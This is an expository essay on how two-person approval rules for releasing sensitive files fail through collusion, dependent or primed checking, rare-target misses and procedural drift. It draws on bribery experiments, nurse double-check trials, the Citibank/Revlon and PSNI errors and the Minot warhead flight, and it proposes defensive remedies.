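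In their first, private choices, both officials favored the corrupt deal only 24% of the time when equally paid and 22% when sharing. If a first refusal had been final, pairs might have done about as much harm as lone officials, instead of nearly twice as much. But the pairs might have chosen differently if they had known there would be no second chance.

The experiment included only 28 pairs, and lone officials' 25% rate partly reflects officials who kept the bribe and did nothing in return, so it is a poor estimate of how many people are corrupt. The experiment provides stronger evidence that a veto can fail when its holder has to keep working with someone who wants the deal.

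### What happens when officials can talk

In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student project at the University of Passau, Horten (2018) isolated the effect of conversation. The study had 177 people play five rounds, with new partners each time. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, which succeeded only if both accepted. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

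Without the chat, individual officials accepted half of the bribes and both officials accepted 25%, as expected if they chose independently. With the chat, the individual rate rose only to 52%, but both officials accepted 41% of the bribes. Both also refused more often, 38% of the time compared with 25%. Talking made the two officials' choices more likely to match, with a correlation of about 0.6. The participants received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society consisted of tearing up a blank sheet of paper, so the 41% rate means little outside the laboratory.

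Two other experiments fit this pattern. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested a rule that two people on the briber's side had to agree without communicating. The rule made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes over repeated rounds. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in China and Germany. Group members could talk and had to agree on one decision. Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both countries, whether offering or taking bribes, except that German women behaved more honestly in groups. The study's dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students.

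These experiments differ in more than communication, since Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch put the second person on the briber's side. Only Horten changed communication and kept the rest of the game the same.

### Joint lying across many experiments

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 34 studies in which groups could lie for money, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. Group scores ranged from 0% for an honest report to 100% for the most profitable lie. The average across experimental conditions was about 36%, so most groups could have made more money by lying more.

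The most common game resembles a request followed by an approval. One player privately rolls a die and reports the number. The second player sees that report, rolls another die and reports a number. Both get paid only if the numbers match, and higher matches pay more. Honest players would match 17% of the time, but the second players reported a match 52% of the time. Pairs reported double sixes, the most profitable result, ten times as often as expected by chance.

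Partners also influenced each other. When the first player claimed a six in every round, 68% of second players claimed a match in every round, compared with 26% of those paired with other first players. Lying increased as the rounds went on, which is a reason to worry about two people who approve each other's work for years.

One experiment offers some support for screening. It sorted people beforehand by whether they tended to follow rules. Pairs of rule followers still lied, but much less than pairs of rule breakers, with scores of 16% and 41% respectively.

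### From student games to vetted staff

A data transfer agent who helps steal classified files can go to prison, but the officials in Schikora's experiment risked 20 cents for each favor, and Leib and colleagues included only experiments that did not punish lying. An honest partner in these games could refuse a corrupt deal but could not report it to security, so proposing one carried almost no risk.

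People also lied less outside the laboratory. Leib and colleagues found average scores of 47% in laboratories and 13% in the field, though most field studies used the same artificial games in other places. Groups lied less when someone other than the experimenter would lose money. These results suggest that corruption rates in student games are higher than they would be in a secure workplace.

Other differences may make collusion more likely in a workplace than in the experiments. A foreign intelligence service can offer far more than 25 euros, the most anyone in Munich earned from the game. In games where one player acts after another, dishonesty rose by 1.3 percentage points for each extra dollar at stake. Colleagues also know each other better than anonymous students do and have more time to talk.

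The exam cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where missile crews belong to the personnel reliability program, shows that vetted staff can break rules together. *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014) reports that investigators found test material on officers' phones while investigating drug use. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, a ring of four officers led the cheating, and 28 officers both sent and received answers.

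By February 2014 investigators had substantiated allegations against 79 officers, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reports. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so about two in five were involved. *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that some had not cheated but had known about the cheating and said nothing.

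The officers' silence about the cheating matters more for two-person rules than the cheating itself. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that investigators thought the cheating might have stayed hidden without the drug inquiry. If each of the 79 officers had independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been less than 2%, so a shared habit of keeping quiet is a better explanation than independent decisions. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, noted that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who had probably adopted the standards they found on arrival.

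Exam results would not have exposed the cheating either. *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that 95.6% of the missile force's 472 retested officers passed, in line with past averages. Commanders had demanded perfect scores, so officers who could pass unaided still had a reason to cheat.

Sharing test answers is much easier to excuse than stealing a weapon or a secret file, and the case does not show how many officers would have helped with a theft. But cheating together could make a later theft easier to arrange. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) describes the sociologist Diego Gambetta's argument that criminals build trust by exchanging compromising information. Two officers who have cheated together already hold such information about each other, and either could use it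 to end the other's career.

Some insiders recruit accomplices, as John Walker did, while others use a colleague's password instead, as Edward Snowden did. Fraud investigators have more data on accomplices. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyzes 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
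|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Nearly half of the known frauds involved at least two people. ACFE suggests that losses were higher in these cases partly because accomplices could get around controls together, though larger frauds may also need more people. The accomplices included suppliers and customers as well as colleagues, and the figures cover only detected frauds. They show that dishonest employees often find partners, but not how often an approver would agree to help.

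Background checks would not have identified most of these employees. The victim organizations had checked 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying.

### How a requester finds a willing approver

The p² calculation assumes that the two people are paired at random, but a corrupt requester will look for a suitable partner. Suppose an organization has 50 approvers, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to help steal a file. The chance that all 50 would refuse is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so a requester who can identify and choose a willing approver succeeds 39% of the time. If the system assigns one approver at random, the chance of success is 1%.

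Requiring a second approver helps less than it might seem if the requester can choose both approvers. The table gives the chance of success for a requester who already wants to steal the file and can tell which approvers are willing to collude.

| Eligible approvers | Requester chooses one | Requester chooses two | System assigns one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 1% |
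| 50 | 39% | 8.9% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% | 1% |

If an organization has 50 approvers, one chosen at random protects better against collusion than two chosen by the requester. Adding approvers to shorten the queue also makes it easier for a requester to find one who will collude, unless the requester can't choose who reviews the request.

The 39% figure applies only if the requester knows whom to ask. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) tested the value of such knowledge in a bribery experiment. Adding a second official reduced corruption because it made the outcome less certain for the briber. But the reduction disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. In an office, a long-serving colleague who knows which coworkers are in debt or never refuse a friend could give a requester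 similar information.

Andrighetto and colleagues studied how cheaters find each other and whether they can trust each other afterward. Participants in groups of six could cheat the experimenter together, but each could also betray their partner for more money. They cooperated more successfully when everyone could see how the others had behaved before. With less information, they tended to betray each other. An organization should therefore be careful about who can see its approval records. Auditors need to know who approves nearly everything, but a thief could use the same information to find a lenient approver.

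### Remedies against collusion

Random assignment works only if the requester cannot keep resubmitting a request until it reaches a willing approver. If each approver has a 1% chance of being willing, a requester who tries ten different approvers has a 9.6% chance of finding one. The system should send a withdrawn or slightly altered request back to the same approver, and it should alert a security team when someone repeatedly cancels requests. A requester may also know who works the night shift. Choosing the approver from several shifts would help, but requests would take longer.

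A randomly assigned approver also needs enough expertise to judge the release. If only three people understand a weapons program well enough to review a map of it, the system can choose only from those three. An organization could split the decision, so that one of the three judges the content while a randomly chosen security officer checks the destination and the reason. Both would have to agree, but the security officer might not notice if the expert deliberately approved the release of a secret.

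The experiments on communication support keeping the approver's first decision private and making a refusal hard to reverse. The requester could answer questions through a recorded channel without learning who asked them. If the approver refused, any new request would go to someone outside the original pair, along with the reason for the refusal. This would make honest mistakes slower to correct but prevent a requester from wearing down a reluctant colleague in private.

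Rotation limits the time two people have to build trust or collect secrets about each other. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a KPMG analysis of 750 fraudsters in which those who colluded tended to be more senior and to have worked longer at the company than those who acted alone. Longer service also gives people more access and opportunities, so trust may not be the main reason for this pattern. Approvers who rotate too quickly would know less about the files they review.

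ACFE compared frauds at organizations that had particular controls with frauds at organizations that did not:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Hotline for reports | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
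| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Much of the difference in these comparisons likely comes from the organizations themselves, since those that rotate staff probably manage other risks well too. Organizations with a code of conduct also had median losses 50% lower than those without one, even though a written code cannot physically stop anyone.

The evidence for separate reporting lines is weaker. The better argument for them is that a manager who controls both people's pay can press them both to approve a release, which would make their decisions depend on one person. ACFE's investigators identified the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases. The other argument is that an approver with a different manager has less to fear from refusing and less to gain from the requester's success, but Leib and colleagues found no significant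 difference in dishonesty between groups whose members earned the same amount from a lie and groups whose members earned different amounts.

Collusion is harder when honest approvers report attempts to recruit them, because the requester has to ask without knowing who will agree. Suppose the requester approaches the 50 approvers one at a time. If honest approvers refuse but never report the approach, the requester finds an accomplice 39% of the time. If each honest approver has a 10% chance of reporting it, the requester finds an accomplice before being reported only 9% of the time. If the chance of a report is 50%, the success rate falls to 2%.

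Rewards can encourage reports, though the table links them to only a 7% reduction in median losses. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds ACFE examined, and more than half of those tips came from employees, so making reporting easy is worthwhile even without rewards. At Malmstrom, officers would have had to report their friends, and probably some of the people they shared a launch center with. A reporting channel to investigators outside the unit would at least keep reports away from the people they concern.

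## Why second reviewers miss errors or approve without checking

An honest approver can still let a bad release through. Suppose a requester attaches the wrong file to 1 request in 100, and the approver misses 1 wrong file in 100. If their mistakes were independent, a wrong file would be released only once in 10,000 requests. But their mistakes are rarely independent when they share the same training, screen and explanation of the task.

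### How one person's error affects the next

Engineers who study accidents at nuclear power plants have a standard way to adjust for this problem. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, defined five levels of dependence between two human actions. Each level moves the checker's miss rate part of the way from its ordinary value toward certain failure:

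miss rate after a colleague's error = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the checker's miss rate when fully independent, and d is the degree of dependence. If k is 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Level of dependence | d | Calculation | Miss rate after a colleague's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 + 1 × 0.01 | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 | 6% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.143 + 0.857 × 0.01 | 15% |
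| High | 1/2 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 + 0 × 0.01 | 100% |

At high dependence, a wrong file goes out about once in 200 requests instead of once in 10,000. Making the approver more careful barely helps in this case, since cutting k from 1% to 0.1% lowers the miss rate only from 50.5% to 50.05%. Greater independence helps much more. Moving from high to low dependence cuts the miss rate from 50% to 6%.

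Dependence between two actions grows when they are close together in time and space, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same order will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up is a better check, and waiting a day makes the second sum almost independent of the first. But if the person misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, they will probably misunderstand it again the next day. An accountant who receives false but believable records has no way to notice, so the accountant's result depends completely on the customer's honesty. Similarly, an approver who sees only the requester's description of a file has no way to notice if that description is false but believable.

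Swain and Guttmann chose the values of d by judgment and offered them as interim figures. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values had no documented technical basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated d from the mistakes of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. For one pair of steps, 5 of 15 students got the first step wrong, and 1 of those 5 also got the later step wrong, giving a d of about 20%. The estimates for eight pairs ranged from 20% to 100%. These figures probably overstate typical dependence, because every pair had at least one student who failed both steps. They also describe one person's successive actions, not one person checking another. The formula is therefore better for comparing ways of organizing a check than for predicting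 how many bad files will get through.

Swain and Guttmann used the 1% starting figure only for checkers who do something active, such as taking their own measurement. They estimated that a checker with a written checklist misses about 10% of errors, and one without written materials about 20%. For a pair in which one person reads out the instructions and watches the other carry them out, they recommended assuming that the reader misses half of the other's errors.

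These estimates drew on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. In one experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about 15% more. Inspections after the sixth found almost nothing. Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to give no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task, because later checkers expect to find nothing wrong.

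### Double-checking medicines

The best measurements of second checks come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it. In 2016 trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records, without knowing whether a second nurse had checked it.

Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of these doses. The two nurses were supposed to work independently, without telling each other what the drug or dose should be. A check counted as primed if one nurse gave the other this kind of information during at least one step.

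| What the nurses did when policy required a second check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses signed for nearly every required double check but almost never did the check that the policy described. The observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed double check and 71 per 100 without one. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing, so these rates include much more than wrong drugs and doses. The double check made no significant difference, even after adjustment for differences among nurses, patients and working conditions.

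Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours a day and cost A$2.7 million a year.

Only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also included only 36 independent checks, which is too few to show whether independent checking works.

Nurses seemed to make fewer errors when they chose to ask for a check. Policy left the decision to them for 1,577 doses, and they asked a colleague to check 416. The error rate was 29 per 100 for those doses and 37 per 100 for the others. Nurses with less than two years of experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure, and a colleague who hears a specific doubt has a reason to look closely. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and the lack of multitasking may itself have reduced errors.

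Researchers can plant errors in a simulation and count how many people catch them. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to scenarios that required either a single or a double check. Pairs who double-checked caught a planted dose error 33% of the time, compared with 9% under single checking. All of the double-checking pairs caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% under single checking.

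These gains look large, but the dose result rests on seven pairs against two, and its confidence interval includes zero effect. The groups also gave different drugs. The double-check group gave insulin, which nurses may treat more cautiously regardless of the rules. In some pairs, the second nurse made things worse by reassuring a colleague who had rightly become suspicious.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a newer trial, compared the two methods directly in simulations containing 640 chances to catch an error. The 82 participating nurses, from two children's hospitals, each used both methods. They caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks.

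One nurse missed 33.7% of errors, so if two nurses' misses had been unrelated, a pair would have missed 0.337 × 0.337 = 11.4%. The pairs actually missed 22.3%. In Swain and Guttmann's formula, these figures give a d of about 49%, almost exactly their value for high dependence, even though the nurses were following a procedure designed to keep them independent. Some errors are hard for anyone to see, so two people's misses overlap even when neither influences the other.

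The average also hides a sharp difference in experience:

| Nurses | Errors caught by single checks | Errors caught by independent double checks |
|---|---|---|
| Less than five years of experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The drop among the less experienced nurses was too small to rule out chance, but they gained nothing measurable from a second checker. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that some of them relied on the second. Independent checking also added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

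Earlier research does not settle whether double checks reduce errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The largest trial, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. Koyama and colleagues report that its error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. Given that difference, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so it probably missed many errors.

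The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organization, is more optimistic. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* cites studies in which a second person caught up to 95% of errors. The highest figures come from pharmacy work, where the second person can compare a finished prescription or a stocked cart with an order, which is easier than following a colleague through every step at a bedside. A release approver's work could resemble either, depending on whether the approver gets a finished file and a clear standard to compare it with.

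Second reviewers also skip most of the steps in many checks, and a signature in a log doesn't show which steps they skipped or why. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants performed a median of one out of seven double-check items. Only 48% checked the dose, the item checked most often. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on why nurses skip the procedure, identifies barriers including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse.

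### Sagan's argument against adding guards

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) replied that extra guards might make the facilities less secure. He drew on engineering, where designers add spare components so that a system keeps working if one fails.

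Sagan described three ways that adding backups can make a system less safe. First, a single failure can defeat every component at once. A second aircraft engine protects against one engine stopping, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an added guard might be working for the thieves. Second, people may shirk because they assume somebody else will act. Third, managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

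Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarizes several replies. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, argued that extra guards can make each guard more or less effective, depending on how an organization uses them. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls. Apostolakis questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy, since a single guard may not be able to do the whole job. Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was making people feel safe.

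Ghaffarzadegan also built a computer model of a guard force. In the model, infiltration by insiders eventually reduced security as the force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself but left the facility more exposed to infiltration. The model shows what would follow if Sagan's assumptions were true, but it contains no data on how often real guards shirk or betray their employers.

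A corrupt guard may be able to open a gate alone, but a corrupt approver cannot release a file alone if the system requires every approver to agree. Each additional approver still adds a risk, because approvers have to read the file to judge it and could copy or describe its contents.

Shirking is a more direct threat, though it has to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a second person. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 90% of bad files. Two independent reviewers would do worse only if shirking made each of them catch fewer than about 68%. Swain and Guttmann similarly call it a misconception that work becomes less reliable when people know a colleague will check it, because the extra errors from carelessness would have to outnumber the errors the checker catches. They knew of no such case in nuclear plants. Results for the less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial suggest that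 it can happen, especially when both people miss the same errors.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to companies that had lent money to Revlon, a cosmetics maker. It also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan's entire principal. Three people had approved the transaction. In February 2021, the federal district court in Manhattan explained how all three missed the error.

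Citibank's loan software could not easily pay the interest alone, so staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and tried to send the principal to an internal "wash account". This required them to direct three separate fields to that account, but they changed only the one labeled "principal".

- A contractor in India entered the payment and changed the one field.
- A second contractor in India reviewed the entries and considered them correct.
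- A Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, after receiving an email from the second contractor that described the principal as going to the wash account.

All three believed that one field was enough. The second and third reviews could catch a typing mistake but not a misunderstanding that the reviewers shared. The email also primed the manager by giving the answer.

Before the payment went out, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not give an amount. The interest was supposed to leave, so the contractor who saw the warning had no reason to find it strange and went ahead.

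A better check would have compared two independent figures. Pfeiffer (2020), writing about medicines, defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. A reviewer at Citibank could have worked out how much should leave the bank and compared it with the total the software was about to send. That total was more than 100 times the correct amount, so the reviewer could have caught the error without understanding the three fields.

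Citibank noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and the district court ruled in their favor. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022.

### The Northern Ireland police spreadsheet

On August 8, 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request for the number of officers and staff at each rank or grade. It published a spreadsheet that also contained the surnames, initials, ranks, locations and departments of nearly 9,500 people, its entire workforce. The file stayed on a public website for less than three hours. The police chief later said that dissident republicans, who have attacked officers, had obtained the information.

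The names came from the force's personnel system. Staff had exported the records to a spreadsheet, then added new worksheets to produce the totals. When they finished, they deleted the worksheets they could see and did not notice that the original records were still in the file.

The spreadsheet then went through a quality check and on to the staff who handle information requests, who published it. The quality checkers reviewed the figures, and the information staff needed to know whether those figures answered the question. Both groups could do their work correctly from the visible table alone, and nobody was specifically assigned to find out what else was in the file.

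The independent review, led by Pete O'Doherty of the City of London Police, criticized the organization for failing to protect its data more actively, rather than blaming one person or team. It made 37 recommendations.

In the police case, unlike Citibank's, reviewers could miss the error without misunderstanding anything, because they all saw the same incomplete view of the file. Converting the spreadsheet to plain text, as DCSA requires for spreadsheets leaving classified systems, would have left out the personnel records. A reviewer could also have checked whether the file was too large for a short table, since thousands of personnel records take up much more space than a few dozen totals.

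### Too many requests and too few bad ones

Most releases are harmless, which makes the harmful ones harder to find. If an approver sees 50 requests a day and 1 in 10,000 contains a secret, the approver will see a secret about once every 200 working days. After several months of safe files, it is natural to expect the next one to be safe too.

Even people who are trying to do well can miss far more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the searchers missed 7% of them. When 1 image in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%. Swain and Guttmann had also noted that factory inspectors found a smaller share of defects when 1% or fewer of the items were defective.

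High volume also leaves less time for each decision. An approver with two hours a day for 50 requests has 2.4 minutes for each. That might be enough to confirm a destination, but not to read a long report.

ISMP lists several ways that checks tend to fail. The checker may work from habit, stop looking once the first details seem right, or trust the colleague too much. A junior checker may also give way to a senior colleague. All of these become more tempting when a request looks like hundreds of earlier ones that were fine.

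Reviewers can also place too much trust in software that prepares a request or recommends an answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors who received advice without planted errors. All of the doctors had been trained to use AI, so knowing that such systems make mistakes did not fully protect them.

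Reviewers can also approve errors because refusing takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-generated labels on images. People who were skeptical of AI found errors more reliably. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong labels. An approver who must write a long explanation for each refusal, but can approve with a click, has the same incentive to approve.

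Programmers who use AI coding agents receive many requests for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requested actions were probably acceptable, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But Anthropic cited approval fatigue as a reason for letting software decide more of the cases.

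An AI system could still help an approver by searching for hidden data or flagging a suspicious paragraph. It is safer for the approver to record a judgment before seeing the software's findings, because seeing them first primes the approver just as a colleague's answer does.

### Making the second check independent

To check the analyst's map independently, the approver would, before opening the file, use the classification guide to list what must not appear, such as radar sites, and note what the partner is entitled to receive. They would then examine the map, and only afterward read the analyst's assurance that it is safe. The approver still needs to know the map's destination and purpose to do this, but not the analyst's conclusion.

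The evidence for independent checks is encouraging but modest. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, nurses found both planted errors more often in independent checks than in primed ones. But only experienced nurses gained in the 2026 trial, so an organization that adds inexperienced approvers to clear a queue may see little benefit.

A second reviewer also needs to be independent of whatever caused the first person's error. ISMP distinguishes mistakes people make on their own, such as a slip in arithmetic, from those caused by their surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will seldom make the same slip but may easily misread the same label. The signers at Bybit made the second kind of mistake because they all relied on the same false web page.

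Many staff do not think the two people need to check separately. In a 2016 survey that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Software can help by withholding the requester's conclusion until the approver has entered their own.

Specific questions also help. ISMP describes a simulation in which nurses used a checklist to look for medicines intended for the wrong patient. They caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identifying details. Similarly, "How many worksheets does this file contain, including hidden ones?" is a better prompt than "Is this file safe to release?" because the approver has to open the file and look instead of guessing.

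### Planting test cases

Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A release system could do the same with files that look harmless but contain invented secrets. The gateway would recognize these files and block them even if the approver approved them, and the approver would learn the result immediately.

If 1 request in 100 were a test, an approver who handled 50 a day would see one every two days, instead of waiting most of a year for a real secret. Later experiments by Wolfe's group support the idea, because short periods of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterward.

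Tests also measure the share of bad files that approvers catch, which approval logs don't show. But a small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If an approver catches 18 out of 20 bad files, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Pooling results across a team gives a better estimate, but it can hide one person who approves everything.

Tests that use planted files have to resemble the failures that matter. If every planted file contains the word "secret" in its header, approvers will learn to search for that word and may still miss a hidden worksheet. Testers should vary the file type, the location of the secret and the apparent requester, including senior people whom an approver may hesitate to refuse. They should also test both reviewers together, because two reviewers who each catch 90% of planted files might miss the same 10%.

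Punishing reviewers for failing tests could backfire, because the easiest way to pass every test is to refuse nearly every file. An organization has to track wrongful refusals as well as missed secrets.

### Sending people fewer requests

ISMP recommends a few double checks at the points of greatest danger rather than one for every high-risk medicine. It advises using barcode scanners for tasks that only require matching a drug, dose and patient. Dividing the work between software and human reviewers in this way also suits data releases. If software could safely handle 40 of an approver's 50 daily requests, the two hours available would allow 12 minutes for each of the remaining 10.

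There is little direct evidence on what happens when an organization removes checks. A cancer center in Singapore made double-checking optional after staff came to see it as a ritual and after an attempt to make the checks independent failed. Reported errors, which had been between six and eight a year, fell to four. The drop does not show that care became safer, because the center counted only incidents that staff reported, but there was no sign of a sharp increase in errors.

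Removing human approval is riskier when someone may be trying to steal data, because a thief will look for the kind of file that no person examines. A nurse's mistakes don't shift to whichever medicine has the weakest check. The automatic route therefore needs a limit on the amount of data, as well as the restrictions on format and destination that suit any release gateway. People should also review a random sample of the files released this way. Reviewing 2% of 10,000 automatic releases would mean reading 200 files, and a thief who sent 50 files through that route would have about a 64% chance of having at least one reviewed.

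## How two-person rules weaken over time

A two-person rule can fail even when both people are paying attention, because people can gradually stop following parts of the procedure. Suppose approvers in the analyst's office are supposed to open every file. During a busy month, they start opening only files from people they don't know. Nothing goes wrong, and the habit stays. An approver who joins the next year learns it as the normal procedure and follows it carefully, so he approves the analyst's map without opening it. This widening gap between a written procedure and what people do is called procedural drift.

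### Why practice moves away from the rule

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described the pressures behind drift by picturing work as moving within three boundaries. Past the first, the organization goes broke; past the second, staff cannot cope with the workload; and past the third, there are accidents. Managers push work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move work toward the third, which people may not see until they have crossed it.

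Rasmussen thought systems with several layers of protection were especially likely to weaken over time, because the failure of one layer has no visible effect while the others still work. A second approval is one such layer. It takes time on every request, and skipping it usually does no harm because the requester has sent the right file. If 1 request in 10,000 contains a secret that only the approver would have caught, an office could skip the check 500 times and still have about a 95% chance that nothing leaked.

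The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to treat luck as evidence of safety. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces the history of the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers first found heat damage to a seal in 1981. They analyzed it, judged the risk acceptable, and treated each safe return as support for that judgment. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. NASA's staff were mostly following the agency's own procedures. In 1985 a manager formally restricted launches because of seal damage, then repeatedly waived the restriction. A two-person rule can erode in the same way, through a series of properly approved exceptions.

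Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational researcher, added that different groups drift in different directions. *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Written orders said that fighters should sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews routinely flew in earlier, and they used a different radio frequency from the fighters. These local habits worked well enough until the groups suddenly depended on each other, and each expected the others to be following the written plan. Snook called this process practical drift. It could affect a data release if the requester and the approver each stopped searching for hidden data because the other was supposed to do it.

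### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, which were supposed to carry dummy warheads. They hung in two groups of six on frames called pylons, and the six missiles on one pylon carried nuclear warheads instead.

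The wrong pylon left storage because the crew in the storage bunker used an outdated paper schedule. Planners had replaced one of the pylons originally chosen for the flight and recorded this in the official movement plan, but the paper schedule did not show the change. The Air Force's investigation, made public that October, found that an informal process had displaced the electronic system for tracking which missiles were ready to move.

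Several checks should still have caught the mistake:

- The storage crew began inspecting the missiles but did not verify all of them before they left.
- The crew that towed the pylons arrived early and took them without checking the warheads or confirming that anyone else had.
- The munitions control center approved the move without verifying that the pylon was ready.
- The bomber's radar navigator inspected only the six missiles under the right wing, which had dummy warheads, and signed for all twelve.
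- The pilot did not make a final check.

The loaded bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Barksdale the next morning and sat there unguarded for another nine hours. That evening a member of the unloading crew noticed something unusual about the missiles, and a supervisor determined that the warheads were real. By then the warheads had been out of the bunker for about 36 hours.

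Nuclear weapons require two qualified people to be present, but a mistaken label led everyone who handled the missiles to think they were unarmed. As a result, neither the guards nor the two-person rule was in place, and nobody had to defeat the rule to get around it. The equivalent in a data release would be a secret file marked as routine, which software then sends through a route that no approver watches.

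In *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), a Defense Science Board task force led by retired Air Force general Larry Welch looked for older causes, which retraining the crews at Minot would not have corrected. It described a long decline in the armed forces' attention to nuclear work after the Cold War, with responsibility moving to less senior officers and to organizations with other priorities.

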